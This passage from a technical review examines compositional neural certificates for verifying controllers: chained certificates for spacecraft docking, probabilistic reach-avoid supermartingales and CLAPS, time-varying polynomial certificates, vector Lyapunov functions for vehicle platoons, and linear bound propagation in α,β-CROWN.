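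The mean times understate how quickly the task gets harder because they leave out the failed runs. If each failed run counts as 12 hours, filtered certificates took almost 20 hours of running time per proof on [−3, 3], ten times as long as on [−2, 2]. On [−1, 1], the same calculation gives 51 hours per proof for unfiltered certificates and 1.4 hours for filtered ones.

The published times contain a small error. The main results give 8,322 seconds as the longest filtered run on [−2, 2], but the appendix lists a run of 10,019 seconds on the same square. The published mean of 6,890 seconds is correct only if it includes the longer run, so 10,019 seconds is almost certainly the true maximum.

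For the unfiltered certificates, Mandal and colleagues wrote their own implementation of the method of Edwards and colleagues instead of using the existing tool, Fossil, which has a slightly different definition of the certificate and a different verifier. This isolates the effect of filtering better, but it doesn't show how well a mature tool would have done. They used the same thresholds and weights for both kinds of certificate, having picked values that worked well in experiments. If that tuning mostly involved filtered certificates, it put the unfiltered ones at a disadvantage.

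### What composition added

Composing certificates extended the proofs to squares where no single certificate had worked. Mandal and colleagues built 16 chains of two to five filtered certificates and ran the last stage of each chain five times. All 80 runs produced a proof.

The largest starting square was [−11, 11], with a chain of five stages. The published times are running totals, so subtracting each total from the next gives the time for each stage:

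| Stage | Starting square | Successful runs | Fastest run | Mean of successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | [−3, 3] | 2 of 5 | 3,650 s | 6,645 s |
| 1 | [−5, 5] | 5 of 5 | 2,876 s | 7,066 s |
| 2 | [−7, 7] | 5 of 5 | 2,632 s | 3,645 s |
| 3 | [−9, 9] | 5 of 5 | 3,761 s | 6,855 s |
| 4 | [−11, 11] | 5 of 5 | 7,722 s | 14,941 s |
| Total | | | 20,641 s | 39,152 s |

Mandal and colleagues report a little over 5.7 hours for this chain, which is the sum of the fastest of five runs at each stage. Someone with five machines could match that time by starting five runs at once and moving to the next stage as soon as one succeeded, but this would use almost 29 machine-hours. On a single machine, the mean times add up to 10.9 hours, which excludes the failures at stage 0. If two in five attempts at that stage succeed and each failure takes the full 12 hours, the expected total is also about 29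 hours.

A chain that starts with a smaller square avoids most of this risk. Mandal and colleagues built another five-stage chain through [−2, 2], [−4, 4], [−6, 6], [−8, 8] and [−10, 10]. All 25 runs succeeded, and the mean times add up to 10.4 hours. This chain covers 17 per cent less area than the one to [−11, 11], but its total time is a better guide to how long composition takes when nobody knows in advance which runs will succeed.

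All these figures are wall time, or elapsed time, and each run used several processor cores at once. For 15 of the runs, the appendix also gives processor time, the total across all cores. It was 8 to 12.5 times the wall time, and about ten times on average. At the average ratio, the fastest runs of the chain to [−11, 11] used about 57 hours of processor time.

### Step size and the luck of each run

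Mandal and colleagues reached [−5, 5] in three ways, which shows the effect of enlarging the square more gradually. The last stage took 2.0 hours on average when it started from [−3, 3], 1.1 hours with [−4, 4] in between, and 0.8 hours when the chain also began one stage earlier, at [−2, 2]. But the extra stages take time too, and the mean times for the whole chains add up to 3.8, 3.7 and 5.3 hours. The first two totals again leave out the failed runs on [−3, 3], so the longest chain is the safest choice for someone with only one machine.

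The fairest comparison between a chain and a single certificate is probably in the appendix. Mandal and colleagues took all five certificates for [−2, 2], not just the one that took the least time, and ran the extension to [−4, 4] twice from each. All ten chains succeeded, in 3.4 to 7.5 hours each, counting both stages. All five 12-hour attempts at a single certificate for [−4, 4] failed.

The same ten chains show how much the time depends on luck. Starting from the same certificate for [−2, 2], the second stage took 5,776 seconds in one run and 20,716 in the other. Over all ten chains, the second stage averaged 10,898 seconds, compared with 6,827 in the main results, where every run built on the certificate that had taken the least time to train.

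Later stages have goals much larger than the dock, so they avoid the final approach, where k-induction also had the most trouble. They are difficult because they cover more space. In the chain to [−11, 11], the last stage needed only 2.6 rounds of training and verification on average, but each round took about an hour and a half, compared with about a quarter of an hour for a single certificate on [−1, 1].

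This growth matters because the original benchmark starts the deputy up to 150 metres away. The square [−11, 11] covers less than 1 per cent of the area within that distance. At two metres per stage, a chain would need about 70 more stages to reach 150 metres, each with a longer boundary to cover than the last.

### What the design can and cannot separate

The study found that, on this task and with these small networks, training in stages produced proofs that training all at once did not. It gives less information about why, because a chain differs from a single certificate in several ways.

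A five-stage chain has five times as many weights as a single pair of networks, so the benefit could come from dividing the certificate, retraining the controller, or having more weights. Two further experiments would help separate these explanations. One would keep a single controller for all stages and train only new certificates. The other would train a single pair of networks with as many weights as the whole chain, although larger networks would take longer to verify.

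Mandal and colleagues used the same small network sizes for single certificates and for every stage of a chain. The failures on [−4, 4] and [−5, 5] therefore show the limit of a single certificate of that size, and a somewhat larger one might have succeeded.

The results also come from one system with four state variables and nearly linear motion. Hobbs and colleagues, the Air Force team that worked with the group, call the result state of the art but say it also shows that current methods can handle only small sets of inputs and actions and fairly simple dynamics. Mandal and colleagues report how long the proofs took, but not how quickly the certified controllers dock or how much fuel they use, so the effect of joint training on performance is unknown.

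Other methods have since worked better on the docking task than the group's early attempts suggested. Kresse and colleagues computed sets of reachable states and proved that three controllers keep the deputy within the speed limit until it docks, from starting positions with x and y both between 70 and 120 metres. The deputy could start with a speed of up to 0.28 metres per second along each axis, and the proof also covers the moments between time steps. The process, including repairs to two of the controllers, took between 15 and 65 minutes on a machine with a graphics processor.

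However, these controllers are digital circuits that divide the state space into cells and apply one fixed thrust throughout each cell. The verifier can therefore look up the action for a cell instead of bounding a neural network's output. Conventional networks remained difficult to verify. According to Kresse and colleagues, no entry in a 2025 verification competition certified the benchmark's full starting region, even though that region is smaller than the one in their study and the competition required only 40 steps.

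## What happens to the guarantee when each stage can fail?

The docking proofs assume that the spacecraft moves exactly as its equations predict. Every stage then succeeds from every state it covers, so a chain of five stages gives as strong a guarantee as a single certificate. Under random disturbances, such as gusts of wind, a designer can usually prove only that each stage succeeds with a certain probability, and the guarantee for the whole chain is the product of these probabilities.

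### A certificate that falls on average

With disturbances, the next state is x' = f(x, π(x), ω), where ω is random, has a known distribution and is independent from step to step. An unlucky ω can push the system back, so V can't fall at every step. Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Control Policies for Stochastic Systems with Reach-avoid Guarantees*, require it to fall on average instead. They call their certificate a reach-avoid supermartingale, after the mathematical term for a random quantity that never rises in expectation. It has a threshold λ greater than 1 and four conditions:

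- V(x) ≥ 0 for every state x;
- V(x) ≤ 1 for every initial state x;
- V(x) ≥ λ for every unsafe state x;
- for every state x outside the goal with V(x) ≤ λ, the expected value of V(x') is at most V(x) − ε, for some fixed ε greater than zero.

The numbers 1 and λ correspond to β and α in the deterministic certificate. The decrease condition now also covers the buffer between them, because a disturbance can push the system into it.

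If the conditions hold, then with probability at least 1 − 1/λ the system reaches the goal without entering the unsafe set. V is never negative, so it can't keep falling by ε on average forever. With probability one, a trajectory therefore either enters the goal or reaches a state where V is at least λ. Until then, the average of V over all trajectories stays at or below its starting value, which is at most 1. If V reached λ on more than a fraction 1/λ of trajectories, that average would exceed 1.

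A guarantee of 90 per cent therefore needs λ = 10, and 99 per cent needs λ = 100, but no finite λ gives certainty. Kong and colleagues' 95 per cent guarantee for continuous time has the same form, with λ = 20.

In the example on a line, the success probability we can prove depends heavily on the choice of V. Suppose each step moves x by 0.5 towards zero with probability 0.8 and by 0.5 away from zero with probability 0.2. The goal is still |x| ≤ 0.5, the initial set |x| ≤ 4 and the unsafe set |x| ≥ 5. The function V(x) = |x|/4 satisfies all four conditions, but it is only 1.25 at the edge of the unsafe set, so it proves a success probability of at least 20 per cent. The steeper function V(x) = 3^(2|x| − 8) is 1 at |x| = 4 and 9 at |x| = 5. Its expected value after a step is 0.8/3 + 0.2 × 3 = 0.867 times its current value, so it also satisfies the conditions, and it proves at least 88.9 per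 cent. The exact probability from x = 4 is 93.75 per cent.

Checking the decrease condition is harder than before, because the verifier has to bound an average over all disturbances. Žikelić and colleagues place a grid over the state space. At each grid point, they divide the disturbances into intervals, bound V(x') on each interval and weight each bound by the interval's probability. To cover the states between grid points, they require an extra decrease, equal to the grid spacing times a constant computed from the Lipschitz constants of the physics, the controller and V.

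With a three-hour limit per run, they certified success probabilities of 93.3 per cent for a two-dimensional linear system, 92.1 per cent for a pendulum and 90.4 per cent for a collision-avoidance task. For comparison, they trained a certificate only for reaching the goal and then worked out what it implied about safety. This gave 83.4 per cent for the linear system, 47.9 per cent for the pendulum and no result for collision avoidance. They also started from poorly trained controllers, and found no certificate for any task when they kept those controllers fixed. When they trained the controller and certificate together, they certified 96.7 per cent for the linear system and 80.9 per cent for collision avoidance, but failed on the pendulum.

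### A tighter bound

In a second paper, Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional Policy Learning in Stochastic Control Systems with Formal Guarantees*, proved that the same certificate gives a stronger guarantee. The system succeeds with probability at least

1 − γᴺ/λ.

Here γ is a number below 1 such that, at every state outside the goal where V is at most λ, the expected value of V after one step is at most γ times its current value. N is a number of steps within which V cannot climb from 1 to λ. It equals (λ − 1)/(L·Δ), rounded down, where L is the Lipschitz constant of V and Δ is the largest distance the state can move in one step.

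The guarantee improves because failure takes time. The ratio of V after t steps to γᵗ also never rises in expectation, and it starts at 1 or less. A trajectory needs at least N steps to bring V up to λ, and by then the ratio is at least λ/γᴺ. By the earlier argument, this happens with probability at most γᴺ/λ. In the line example, γ is 0.867 and the system needs at least two steps to get from 4 to 5, so the steeper certificate gives a guarantee of 1 − 0.867²/9, or 91.7 per cent.

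The gain is smaller than in the paper's example, where γ = 0.99, L = 5 and Δ = 0.1 reduce the λ needed for a 99.9 per cent guarantee from 1,000 to about 100. These values cannot occur together, because γ = 0.99 requires V to fall by about 1 per step on average where it is close to 100, while L and Δ limit any change in V to 0.5 per step. The smallest γ that this limit allows makes γᴺ about 0.37, so a 99.9 per cent guarantee needs λ of about 370. In general, when single steps change V by little compared with λ, the new method reduces the bound on the failure probability by a factor of at most about 2.7.

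### Learning a graph of subtasks

The tighter bound is part of a method called CLAPS (Compositional Learning for Probabilistic Specifications). The user describes the task in a small language, SpectRL, which can express reaching a region, staying within certain states on the way, doing one task after another, and doing either of two tasks. CLAPS translates the description into a graph without loops. Each node is a region of states, and each edge is a reach-avoid task from one region to another.

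Žikelić and colleagues then work through the graph as follows, where p is the success probability that the user requires for the whole task:

1. Order the regions so that every edge leads forwards, and give the starting region a probability of 1.
2. For the next region in the order, consider only the incoming edges that start from regions with a probability of at least p. The others cannot be part of a solution, because multiplying by another probability never raises the total.
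3. For each remaining edge, train a controller and a certificate, and search for the highest probability that the certificate can prove.
4. Multiply this by the probability of the region where the edge starts. Give the new region the largest such product.
5. Repeat from step 2 until every region has a probability. If the final region's probability is at least p, trace the best path back to the start and use its controllers in order.

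Step 2 avoids training for edges that cannot help. Multiplying the probabilities is valid because each edge's guarantee holds from every state in its starting region, and new disturbances do not depend on old ones. So wherever the first controller enters the second controller's starting region, the second succeeds with at least its certified probability.

### The Nine Rooms experiment

Žikelić and colleagues tested CLAPS on a square divided into a three-by-three grid of rooms, with some walls between them. A point starts near the centre of the bottom left room and has to reach the centre of the top right room without touching a wall. The state is the point's position. At each step the controller moves the point by up to 0.1 in each direction, and random noise perturbs the move.

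They first tried to learn one controller and one certificate for the whole task. The controller from ordinary reinforcement learning sometimes collided with a wall, and the attempt to certify a controller timed out without proving any success probability. They then divided the task into edges between room centres, with a limit of four hours per edge.

The best path they certified has three edges. It goes up one room with probability at least 72.3 per cent, across two rooms with 61.5 per cent, and up to the goal with 74.5 per cent. The product is

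0.723 × 0.615 × 0.745 = 0.331.

The paper gives 33.0 per cent for the whole task, and the difference probably comes from rounding. The simplest route, through the bottom right room, could not be certified.

Using shorter edges did not always improve the overall guarantee. The direct edge from the bottom left room to the bottom right one had a guarantee of 57.7 per cent. Stopping in the middle room of that row splits the route into two edges with guarantees of 75.1 and 71.4 per cent, whose product is 53.6 per cent. The paper also lists edges that form a five-edge path to the goal. Each has a higher probability than the 61.5 per cent edge above, but their product is 19.5 per cent.

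### What multiplication costs

If ten stages each succeed with probability 75 per cent, the product of their probabilities is less than 6 per cent. To guarantee 99 per cent for the whole task, each stage needs about 99.9 per cent, since 0.999¹⁰ is about 0.99. Under the simple bound, every stage needs λ of about 1,000, while a single certificate for the whole task would need only 100. A higher λ means V has to rise more steeply between the initial and unsafe states, which makes V harder to train and verify.

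In the deterministic chain of Mandal and colleagues, every factor is 1, so adding a stage does not lower the guarantee. When stages can fail, a designer has to weigh how much easier small stages are to train against how much the guarantee drops as more probabilities are multiplied.

The product is only a lower bound, however, so the true success rate may be much higher. None of the Nine Rooms trajectories that Žikelić and colleagues plotted for the three certified controllers hit a wall. If each of those controllers actually succeeded 99 per cent of the time, the whole path would succeed 97 per cent of the time, almost three times the certified figure.

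Part of the gap arises within each stage, because the proof treats a trajectory as failed once V reaches λ, even if the state is safe and the system would still have reached the goal. Another part comes from joining the stages, because each factor assumes that the previous controller delivered the system to the worst state in the region. *Stochastic Minimum-Cost Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that certificates give lower bounds because computing the exact probability is usually impractical. Simulation can estimate the true rate, but only over a limited number of steps.

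### One certificate per time step

A task can also be divided by time instead of by region. *Time-Varying Reach-Avoid Control Certificates for Stochastic Systems* (Mazouz, Laurenti and Lahijanian, March 2026) proposes a separate function Rᵢ for each number of remaining steps i. Unlike V, Rᵢ is high where success is likely. It approximates from below the probability of reaching the goal safely within i steps.

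That probability is 1 in the goal and 0 in the unsafe set. Everywhere else, it is 0 if no steps remain, and otherwise it is the expected probability at the next state with one fewer step left. In the line example with noise, a state with |x| between 0.5 and 1 has a probability of 0.8 with one step left, because one step towards zero enters the goal.

A smooth function can't copy the jumps at the edges of these sets, so the conditions allow two kinds of error, aᵢ and bᵢ, both at least zero. Every Rᵢ must be nonnegative and satisfy the following:

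- Rᵢ(x) ≤ 1 + aᵢ in the goal;
- Rᵢ(x) ≤ aᵢ in the unsafe set, and R₀(x) ≤ a₀ at every other state outside the goal;
- for i ≥ 1 and every other state outside the goal, Rᵢ(x) is at most the expected value of Rᵢ₋₁(x'), minus aᵢ₋₁, plus aᵢ + bᵢ.

The probability of success within H steps from an initial state x is then at least R_H(x) − a_H − (b₁ + … + b_H). Each extra time step adds an error term rather than multiplying the guarantee by another probability. Each Rᵢ covers the rest of the task from its state, so we don't have to assume the worst state at each handover.

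Mazouz and colleagues show that the reach-avoid supermartingale is a special case, with one function, 1 − V/λ, for all time steps and no allowance for error. The allowance matters a lot when the functions are polynomials, because without it a polynomial has to be exactly zero throughout the unsafe set. On one two-dimensional system, with polynomials of degree 20 and one function for all steps, the supermartingale conditions gave a guarantee of 34 per cent and the relaxed conditions gave 81 per cent.

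Sum-of-squares optimization finds the polynomials by turning each condition into a requirement that some polynomial be a sum of squares. For a given controller, this is a convex problem, so a solver can find the best solution without a counterexample-guided loop. But the controller must be polynomial too, so these results do not cover neural network controllers.

For a linear aircraft model with three state variables and a limit of 20 steps, a single polynomial of degree 20 proved nothing. Using one polynomial of degree 6 per step, it took 263 seconds to prove an 82 per cent chance of success, compared with 99 per cent in simulation. For the temperatures of two rooms over ten steps, a single polynomial of degree 12 proved 57 per cent in 416 seconds, and using one polynomial of degree 8 per step proved 81 per cent in 453 seconds.

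### Solving the steps in sequence

The March method solves for all the polynomials at once, so its worst-case computation grows with the cube of the number of steps. *Scalable Synthesis of Time-Varying Stochastic Control Certificates via Sequential Optimization*, a later paper by the same researchers (Mazouz, Laurenti and Lahijanian, 2026), divides the problem into smaller ones. The new method solves for R₀ and R₁ together, fixes them, then solves for R₂, and continues up to R_H. Each problem is the same size, so total computation grows in proportion to the number of steps and memory use stays constant.

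The resulting guarantee is still valid, because every polynomial satisfies the same conditions as before, but it is usually weaker for polynomials of the same degree. The joint method adjusts all the polynomials to maximize the bound on the initial states. The sequential method uses the initial states only at the last step. A polynomial of limited degree can't be accurate everywhere, and by then the solver can no longer make the earlier polynomials more accurate where that would improve the bound.

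Mazouz and colleagues tried two ways to guide the earlier steps. One makes each Rᵢ high at states sampled evenly from the safe set. The other simulates trajectories from the initial set and makes Rᵢ high at the states they occupy when i steps remain. Sampling evenly gave better results for reach-avoid tasks. On the aircraft, with degree-8 polynomials, it gave a guarantee of 74.6 per cent in 23 seconds, compared with 59.6 per cent in 17 seconds for simulated trajectories.

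The table compares the joint and sequential methods under even sampling. The last column gives the sequential result at the highest degree reported.

| System | State variables | Steps | Degree | Jointly | In sequence | In sequence, highest degree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear system | 1 | 20 | 8 | 99.4%, 7 s | 96.5%, 0.6 s | 99.8%, 6 s (degree 20) |
| Contraction map | 2 | 20 | 16 | 93.6%, 387 s | 91.6%, 14 s | 99.5%, 97 s (degree 28) |
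| Aircraft | 3 | 20 | 8 | 88.6%, 717 s | 74.6%, 23 s | 95.6%, 685 s (degree 20) |
| Two rooms | 2 | 10 | 8 | 81.6%, 453 s | 68.6%, 36 s | 97.6%, 787 s (degree 24) |
| Three rooms | 3 | 10 | 2 | 24.6%, 429 s | 20.4%, 163 s | 71.6%, 927 s (degree 6) |

At the same degree, the sequential method lost 2 to 14 percentage points compared with the joint method but was about 3 to 32 times faster. The saved time and memory allow polynomials of higher degree, which can more than make up for the loss. On the aircraft, the joint method ran out of memory at degree 10, so its best result was 88.6 per cent. The sequential method proved 95.6 per cent with degree 20 in slightly less time.

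Some of the highest bounds look wrong, though. The contraction map is a system that pulls the state towards the origin while rotating it. Its published equations and noise imply that trajectories from one corner of the initial set have about an 8 per cent chance of being outside the safe set after two steps, long before they could reach the goal, so no valid bound could exceed about 92 per cent. The 97.6 per cent bound for two rooms is also well above the 85 per cent success rate in the March paper's simulations. Either the experiments used different settings from the published ones, or some of the bounds are invalid. The table is therefore better evidence about the relative speed of the two methods than about the reliability of these systems.

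The sequential method can also design the controller, choosing a new polynomial controller for each step along with Rᵢ. It then cannot use simulated trajectories for guidance, because the controllers for the earlier steps do not exist yet. For the aircraft over 20 steps, the joint method certified a success probability of 97.6 per cent with degree 4 in 3,368 seconds. The sequential method certified only 70.6 per cent with degree 4, in 236 seconds, but 96.1 per cent with degree 8, in 734 seconds. On a quadrotor model with eight state variables, the joint method ran out of memory even at the lowest degree tried, while the sequential method found controllers with a certified success probability of 97.8 per cent over 20 steps.

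## Can a system be split by its components instead?

A chain of certificates divides the states into regions, but every stage still involves all of the system's variables. That is manageable for a spacecraft with four variables, but a line of 50 vehicles, each with a speed and a gap to the vehicle ahead, has 100, far too many for a verifier to cover at once. However, each vehicle reacts directly to only a few others. A designer can therefore give each vehicle, or subsystem, a certificate that depends only on its own state, and separately limit how strongly the subsystems disturb one another.

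If each vehicle reacts only to the one ahead, the verifier needs four variables to check each vehicle, whether the line has 10 vehicles or 300. The number of checks grows with the length of the line.

The certificates are usually Lyapunov functions, and the resting point is a desired state, such as equal speeds and gaps. Together, these functions form a vector Lyapunov function. *Compositionally Verifiable Vector Neural Lyapunov Functions for Stability Analysis* (Liu, Meng and colleagues, 2024) traces the idea to the 1960s and its popularity for large systems to the 1970s and 1980s.

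### Two coupled subsystems

Suppose two subsystems have one variable each and move as follows at every step:

x₁' = 0.5x₁ + 0.3x₂

x₂' = 0.2x₁ + 0.6x₂

Let V₁ = |x₁| and V₂ = |x₂|. The size of a sum is at most the sum of the sizes, so

V₁(x₁') ≤ 0.5V₁(x₁) + 0.3V₂(x₂)

V₂(x₂') ≤ 0.2V₁(x₁) + 0.6V₂(x₂)

Without the coupling, V₁ would halve at each step and V₂ would fall by 40 per cent. The gains, 0.3 and 0.2, limit how much each subsystem can add to the other. V₁ can still rise, for example when x₁ is 0 and x₂ is 1. But the coefficients in each row add up to 0.8, so the larger of V₁ and V₂ falls by at least 20 per cent per step, and both go to zero.

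The four coefficients form the comparison matrix. In general, call its rows (a, b) and (c, d), with no negative entries. Imagine a second system, W, that starts at the same values as V and follows the two inequalities as exact equations. Since no coefficient is negative, larger values at one step never lead to smaller values at the next, so V₁ and V₂ never exceed W₁ and W₂. If W shrinks to zero, V does too. For two subsystems, this happens whenever a and d are below 1 and

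(1 − a)(1 − d) > bc.

This is called a small-gain condition because such conditions always hold if the gains are small enough, as *Computing Lyapunov functions using deep neural networks* (2020) explains.

If both gains are changed to 0.6 and each subsystem halves its own state, each subsystem is stable alone, but the condition fails because 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 is less than 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. The combined system is indeed unstable. Starting from x₁ = x₂ = 1, both values rise to 1.1 and keep growing by 10 per cent per step.

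Requiring every row to add up to less than 1 is simpler but stricter than the small-gain condition. The rows (0.5, 0.8) and (0.1, 0.6) satisfy the small-gain condition, although the first adds up to 1.3. Halving V₁ changes the rows to (0.5, 0.4) and (0.2, 0.6), which pass both tests. Training can learn this kind of rescaling, so the stricter test may rule out few additional systems.

### Ten coupled oscillators

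Liu and colleagues studied ten Van der Pol oscillators, each with two variables, joined by weak random links. They considered existing solvers unable to handle all 20 variables together. The oscillators have no controllers, so the task was to prove which starting states lead the system to settle at rest. They first trained a Lyapunov network for each oscillator, ignoring the others.

Near the resting point, they used quadratic functions and a comparison matrix. They call this test "inherently conservative", and the region it proves can be very small. To enlarge it, they chose an inner and an outer threshold for each oscillator. The solver had to prove that each Vᵢ falls at some minimum rate between its two thresholds whenever the other oscillators are below their outer thresholds. If so, every oscillator drops below its inner threshold in finite time and stays there. The inner thresholds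 are also the outer thresholds of a smaller region already proved. The solver can bound the effect of each link separately, so no query involves more than two oscillators.

In the sparser of two oscillator networks, the best certificates reached thresholds 33 per cent as high as those for isolated oscillators, after 10.7 hours of verification on a 32-core machine. In the denser network, they reached 23 per cent after about 10 hours, and smaller neural certificates with two layers of 20 units yielded no proof. Polynomial certificates from sum-of-squares optimization reached only 15 per cent in the sparser network and 9 per cent in the denser one.

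### Disturbances that travel down a line

A platoon, or line of vehicles driving together, can be stable and still drive badly. A small change in the first vehicle's speed may grow from one vehicle to the next until those at the back repeatedly stop and start. String stability means that disturbances do not grow in this way. Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Synthesis and Verification of String Stable Neural Certificates for Interconnected Systems*, express it as a bound on the effect of disturbances that does not depend on the number of vehicles. Each certificate must satisfy

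Vᵢ(xᵢ') ≤ Σⱼ γᵢⱼVⱼ(xⱼ) + ψ|dᵢ|,

where j runs over subsystem i and its neighbours, dᵢ is the disturbance and ψ is a constant. The gains γᵢⱼ in each row must add up to at most 1 − ε. The largest V in the platoon then shrinks by a factor of at least 1 − ε per step, apart from what disturbances add. In the long run, it is at most ψ/ε times the largest disturbance. With ψ = 1 and ε = 0.2, that is five times, for any number of vehicles.

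Zhou and colleagues trained the gains, certificates and controllers together in a counterexample-guided loop. They trained a network to predict the motion instead of assuming that its equations were known. They then measured the network's errors on a grid of states and made the inequality stricter to allow for them. The guarantee therefore depends on a correct Lipschitz constant for the real system, because that constant is used to bound the error between grid points.

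In one simulation, a slow oscillation of 7 metres per second disturbed the platoon. The speed error grew by a factor of up to 4.6 from one vehicle to the next with the original controller, while the largest factor with the certified controller was 0.99.

### Reusing one certificate many times

If two subsystems have the same equations, controllers and kinds of neighbours, one proof can cover both. *Compositional Neural Certificates for Networked Dynamical Systems* (Zhang, Xiu and colleagues, 2023) uses this to extend a certificate for five trucks to any longer platoon. Each truck responds to the trucks in front of and behind it. The first and last trucks keep their own certificates, and the middle three share one. Every additional truck can use the shared certificate, because each truck in the longer platoon has the same kinds of neighbours as one of the original five.

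Zhou and colleagues (2025) measured the time saved by reuse. The times in both columns below include training and verification, with a limit of four hours.

| Network | Subsystems | Training all subsystems | With reuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle platoon | 10 | 1,773 s | 1,108 s |
| Vehicle platoon | 50 | Timed out | 1,108 s |
| Drone formation | 6 | Timed out | 1,200 s |
| Drone formation | 20 | Timed out | 1,210 s |
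| Microgrid (small power network) | 10 | Timed out | 920 s |
| Microgrid (small power network) | 50 | Timed out | 1,051 s |

Small queries alone were not enough here, since even six drones timed out without reuse.

*Neural Cooperative Reach-While-Avoid Certificates for Interconnected Systems* (Zhou, Wu and Yang, January 2026) applies reuse to reach-while-avoid tasks. Each vehicle or robot has a Lyapunov function Vᵢ for its goal and a barrier function hᵢ, which in this paper is zero or more on safe states. The rate of change of hᵢ must be at least a weighted sum of its own value and its neighbours' values, and the neighbours' weights cannot be negative. If hᵢ falls to zero while the neighbours' values are zero or more, it therefore can't fall further. Unlike the certificate of Mandal and colleagues, this pair of functions also proves that each subsystem stays in its goal and remains safe after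 it arrives.

A robot's neighbours can change as robots move in and out of range. An out-of-range robot adds nothing to Vᵢ, so a comparison matrix that includes every possible neighbour still gives a valid upper bound.

Training and verifying a platoon of three following vehicles took 37 minutes. Doing the same from scratch took two hours for six vehicles and timed out for 30 and 300. Zhou and colleagues then reused the three-vehicle certificates and controllers for 30 and 300 vehicles without further training or verification. Certification made the controllers slightly less accurate, raising the speed-tracking error from 0.38 to 0.43.

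However, their reuse theorem doesn't cover these larger platoons. It matches every vehicle in the new platoon with a different vehicle in the old one, which is impossible when the new platoon is longer. The extension needs a separate match for each vehicle and its neighbours, as in the truck example.

It also needs a coupling condition that still holds when the network changes size. Suppose every subsystem in a line keeps 0.2 of its own value at each step and adds 0.45 of each neighbour's. A line of five is stable, but a line of six is not. A stable comparison matrix for a small network therefore doesn't guarantee one for a larger network of identical parts. The row test rejects this coupling even in a line of three, because the middle row adds up to 1.1, which is above the limit of 1. If vehicles react only to those ahead, a longer line also stays stable, because no disturbance can travel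 back to its source, though the disturbance may still grow as it moves down the line.

### When the local checks are still too large

Communication delays enlarge each check, because a vehicle's next move can depend on where its neighbours were several steps ago. In *Neural Vector Lyapunov-Razumikhin Certificates for Delayed Interconnected Systems*, Zhou, Wang and Yang (2026) reduced the work through reuse and by checking only the recent histories that the system could reach from its starting states before entering a smaller region. Within that region, they proved a stronger condition for all states.

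With a five-hour limit and one-step delays, verifying a platoon of ten vehicles took 385 seconds with both reuse and the restriction on histories, and 4,753 seconds with the restriction alone. For 50 vehicles, using both took 377 seconds, and the restriction alone timed out. Reuse alone timed out in every test, including the small ones. Raising the longest delay from one step to five barely changed the times, which is odd because the method as described places a grid over all the past states, so the work should grow enormously.

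### What the coupling condition misses

A system can be stable and still fail the coupling condition. Take the unstable example with gains of 0.6 and reverse the sign of one link:

x₁' = 0.5x₁ + 0.6x₂

x₂' = −0.6x₁ + 0.5x₂

With Vᵢ = |xᵢ|, the comparison matrix is the same as before, so the condition fails again. But this system is stable, because each step rotates the state and brings it 22 per cent closer to the origin. The inequalities capture the strength of each link, but not whether it pushes the other subsystem towards or away from rest.

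A single function of both variables, x₁² + x₂², proves stability because each step multiplies it by 0.61. Squaring the first equation gives a cross term of 0.6x₁x₂ and squaring the second gives −0.6x₁x₂, so they cancel when the squares are added.

Some methods keep these terms until the end so that they can cancel. Alavi, Zamani and Jafarpour (2026), in *Data-Driven Compositional Safety Verification of Interconnected Monotone Systems*, do this for barrier functions. They let each subsystem's bound include a term that depends on its own state and its neighbours' states, provided that the sum of these terms across the network is never positive. This method requires only the individual subsystems to be monotone, whereas their earlier method required the whole system to be monotone.

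In this method, a state counts as unsafe only if every subsystem is in its own unsafe set at the same time. Ruling out the failure of any single subsystem would take a separate certificate for each one. The condition on the sum also involves the whole network, but it reduces to one simple inequality per subsystem when the subsystems have one variable each, the links are symmetric, and the extra term has a shared form.

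### Which problems suit which split

Splitting by component suits systems with many variables but few strong links between them, such as platoons, drone formations and power networks. It helps most when the same part appears many times. Splitting by region suits systems with few variables that all depend strongly on one another, where verification is hard because the area to cover is large.

The docking spacecraft could in principle use either approach. Its position along an axis changes only through its velocity along that axis, so those two variables belong in the same component. The two axes barely affect each other, because the orbital terms that link them are tiny. A designer could therefore give each axis its own controller and certificate, and replace the overall speed limit with a stricter limit of 0.14 metres per second on each axis. But the spacecraft might come within the docking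 square's bounds on one axis before the other, so each certificate would also have to prove that the spacecraft stays within the bounds on its axis.

The two kinds of split can be combined. Liu and colleagues do this by using one function per oscillator and extending the proof outwards through nested regions. Alavi and colleagues divide each subsystem's states into cells and check every cell. Neither study gives each subsystem its own chain of controllers like the one in the docking study. That would be harder, because neighbouring subsystems could be at different stages, and each certificate would have to allow for every combination of stages.

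## When is one certificate with a stronger verifier enough?

A designer can keep one certificate and one controller for the whole task and improve the verifier instead of training several certificates. The verifier divides the region of states into boxes and proves that the conditions hold on each one. The designer then doesn't have to choose nested sets or switch between controllers. But the same two networks must satisfy the conditions everywhere in the region, and the proof may need billions of boxes.

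### Replacing bends with straight lines

Much of this work uses the verifier α,β-CROWN, whose name is unrelated to a certificate's thresholds α and β. In their 2026 tutorial, Li and colleagues explain its two main techniques, linear bound propagation and branch-and-bound.

Linear bound propagation encloses every ReLU between two straight lines. If the input z of a ReLU lies between l and u, there are three cases:

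- If u ≤ 0, the ReLU is off and its output is exactly 0.
- If l ≥ 0, the ReLU is on and its output is exactly z.
- If l < 0 < u, its output is at least s·z, for any slope s from 0 to 1, and at most u(z − l)/(u − l).

The verifier starts at the network's output and substitutes these lines layer by layer until only the state variables remain. The result is a linear function that never exceeds the true value, and computing its minimum over a box takes one line of arithmetic. The pass takes about as much computation as evaluating one gradient.

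For example, take the line example again, where each step moves x by 0.5 towards zero and V must fall by at least 0.5. Suppose the trained certificate has a bend, so that V(x) = x + ReLU(x − 2) for positive x. For x between 1 and 4, the decrease is

V(x) − V(x − 0.5) = 0.5 + ReLU(x − 2) − ReLU(x − 2.5).

This equals 0.5 up to x = 2, rises to 1 at x = 2.5 and stays there, so the condition holds. To prove it over the whole box, the verifier replaces ReLU(x − 2) with its lower line, s(x − 2), and ReLU(x − 2.5), which the formula subtracts, with its upper line, 0.5(x − 1). The lower bound is then

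0.5 + s(x − 2) − 0.5(x − 1).

With s = 0, this falls to −1 at x = 4, and with s = 1, it falls to −0.5 at x = 1. The best choice is s = 0.5, which gives 0 everywhere. That is much better than the −4 from bounding V(x) and V(x') separately, but still below the required 0.5.

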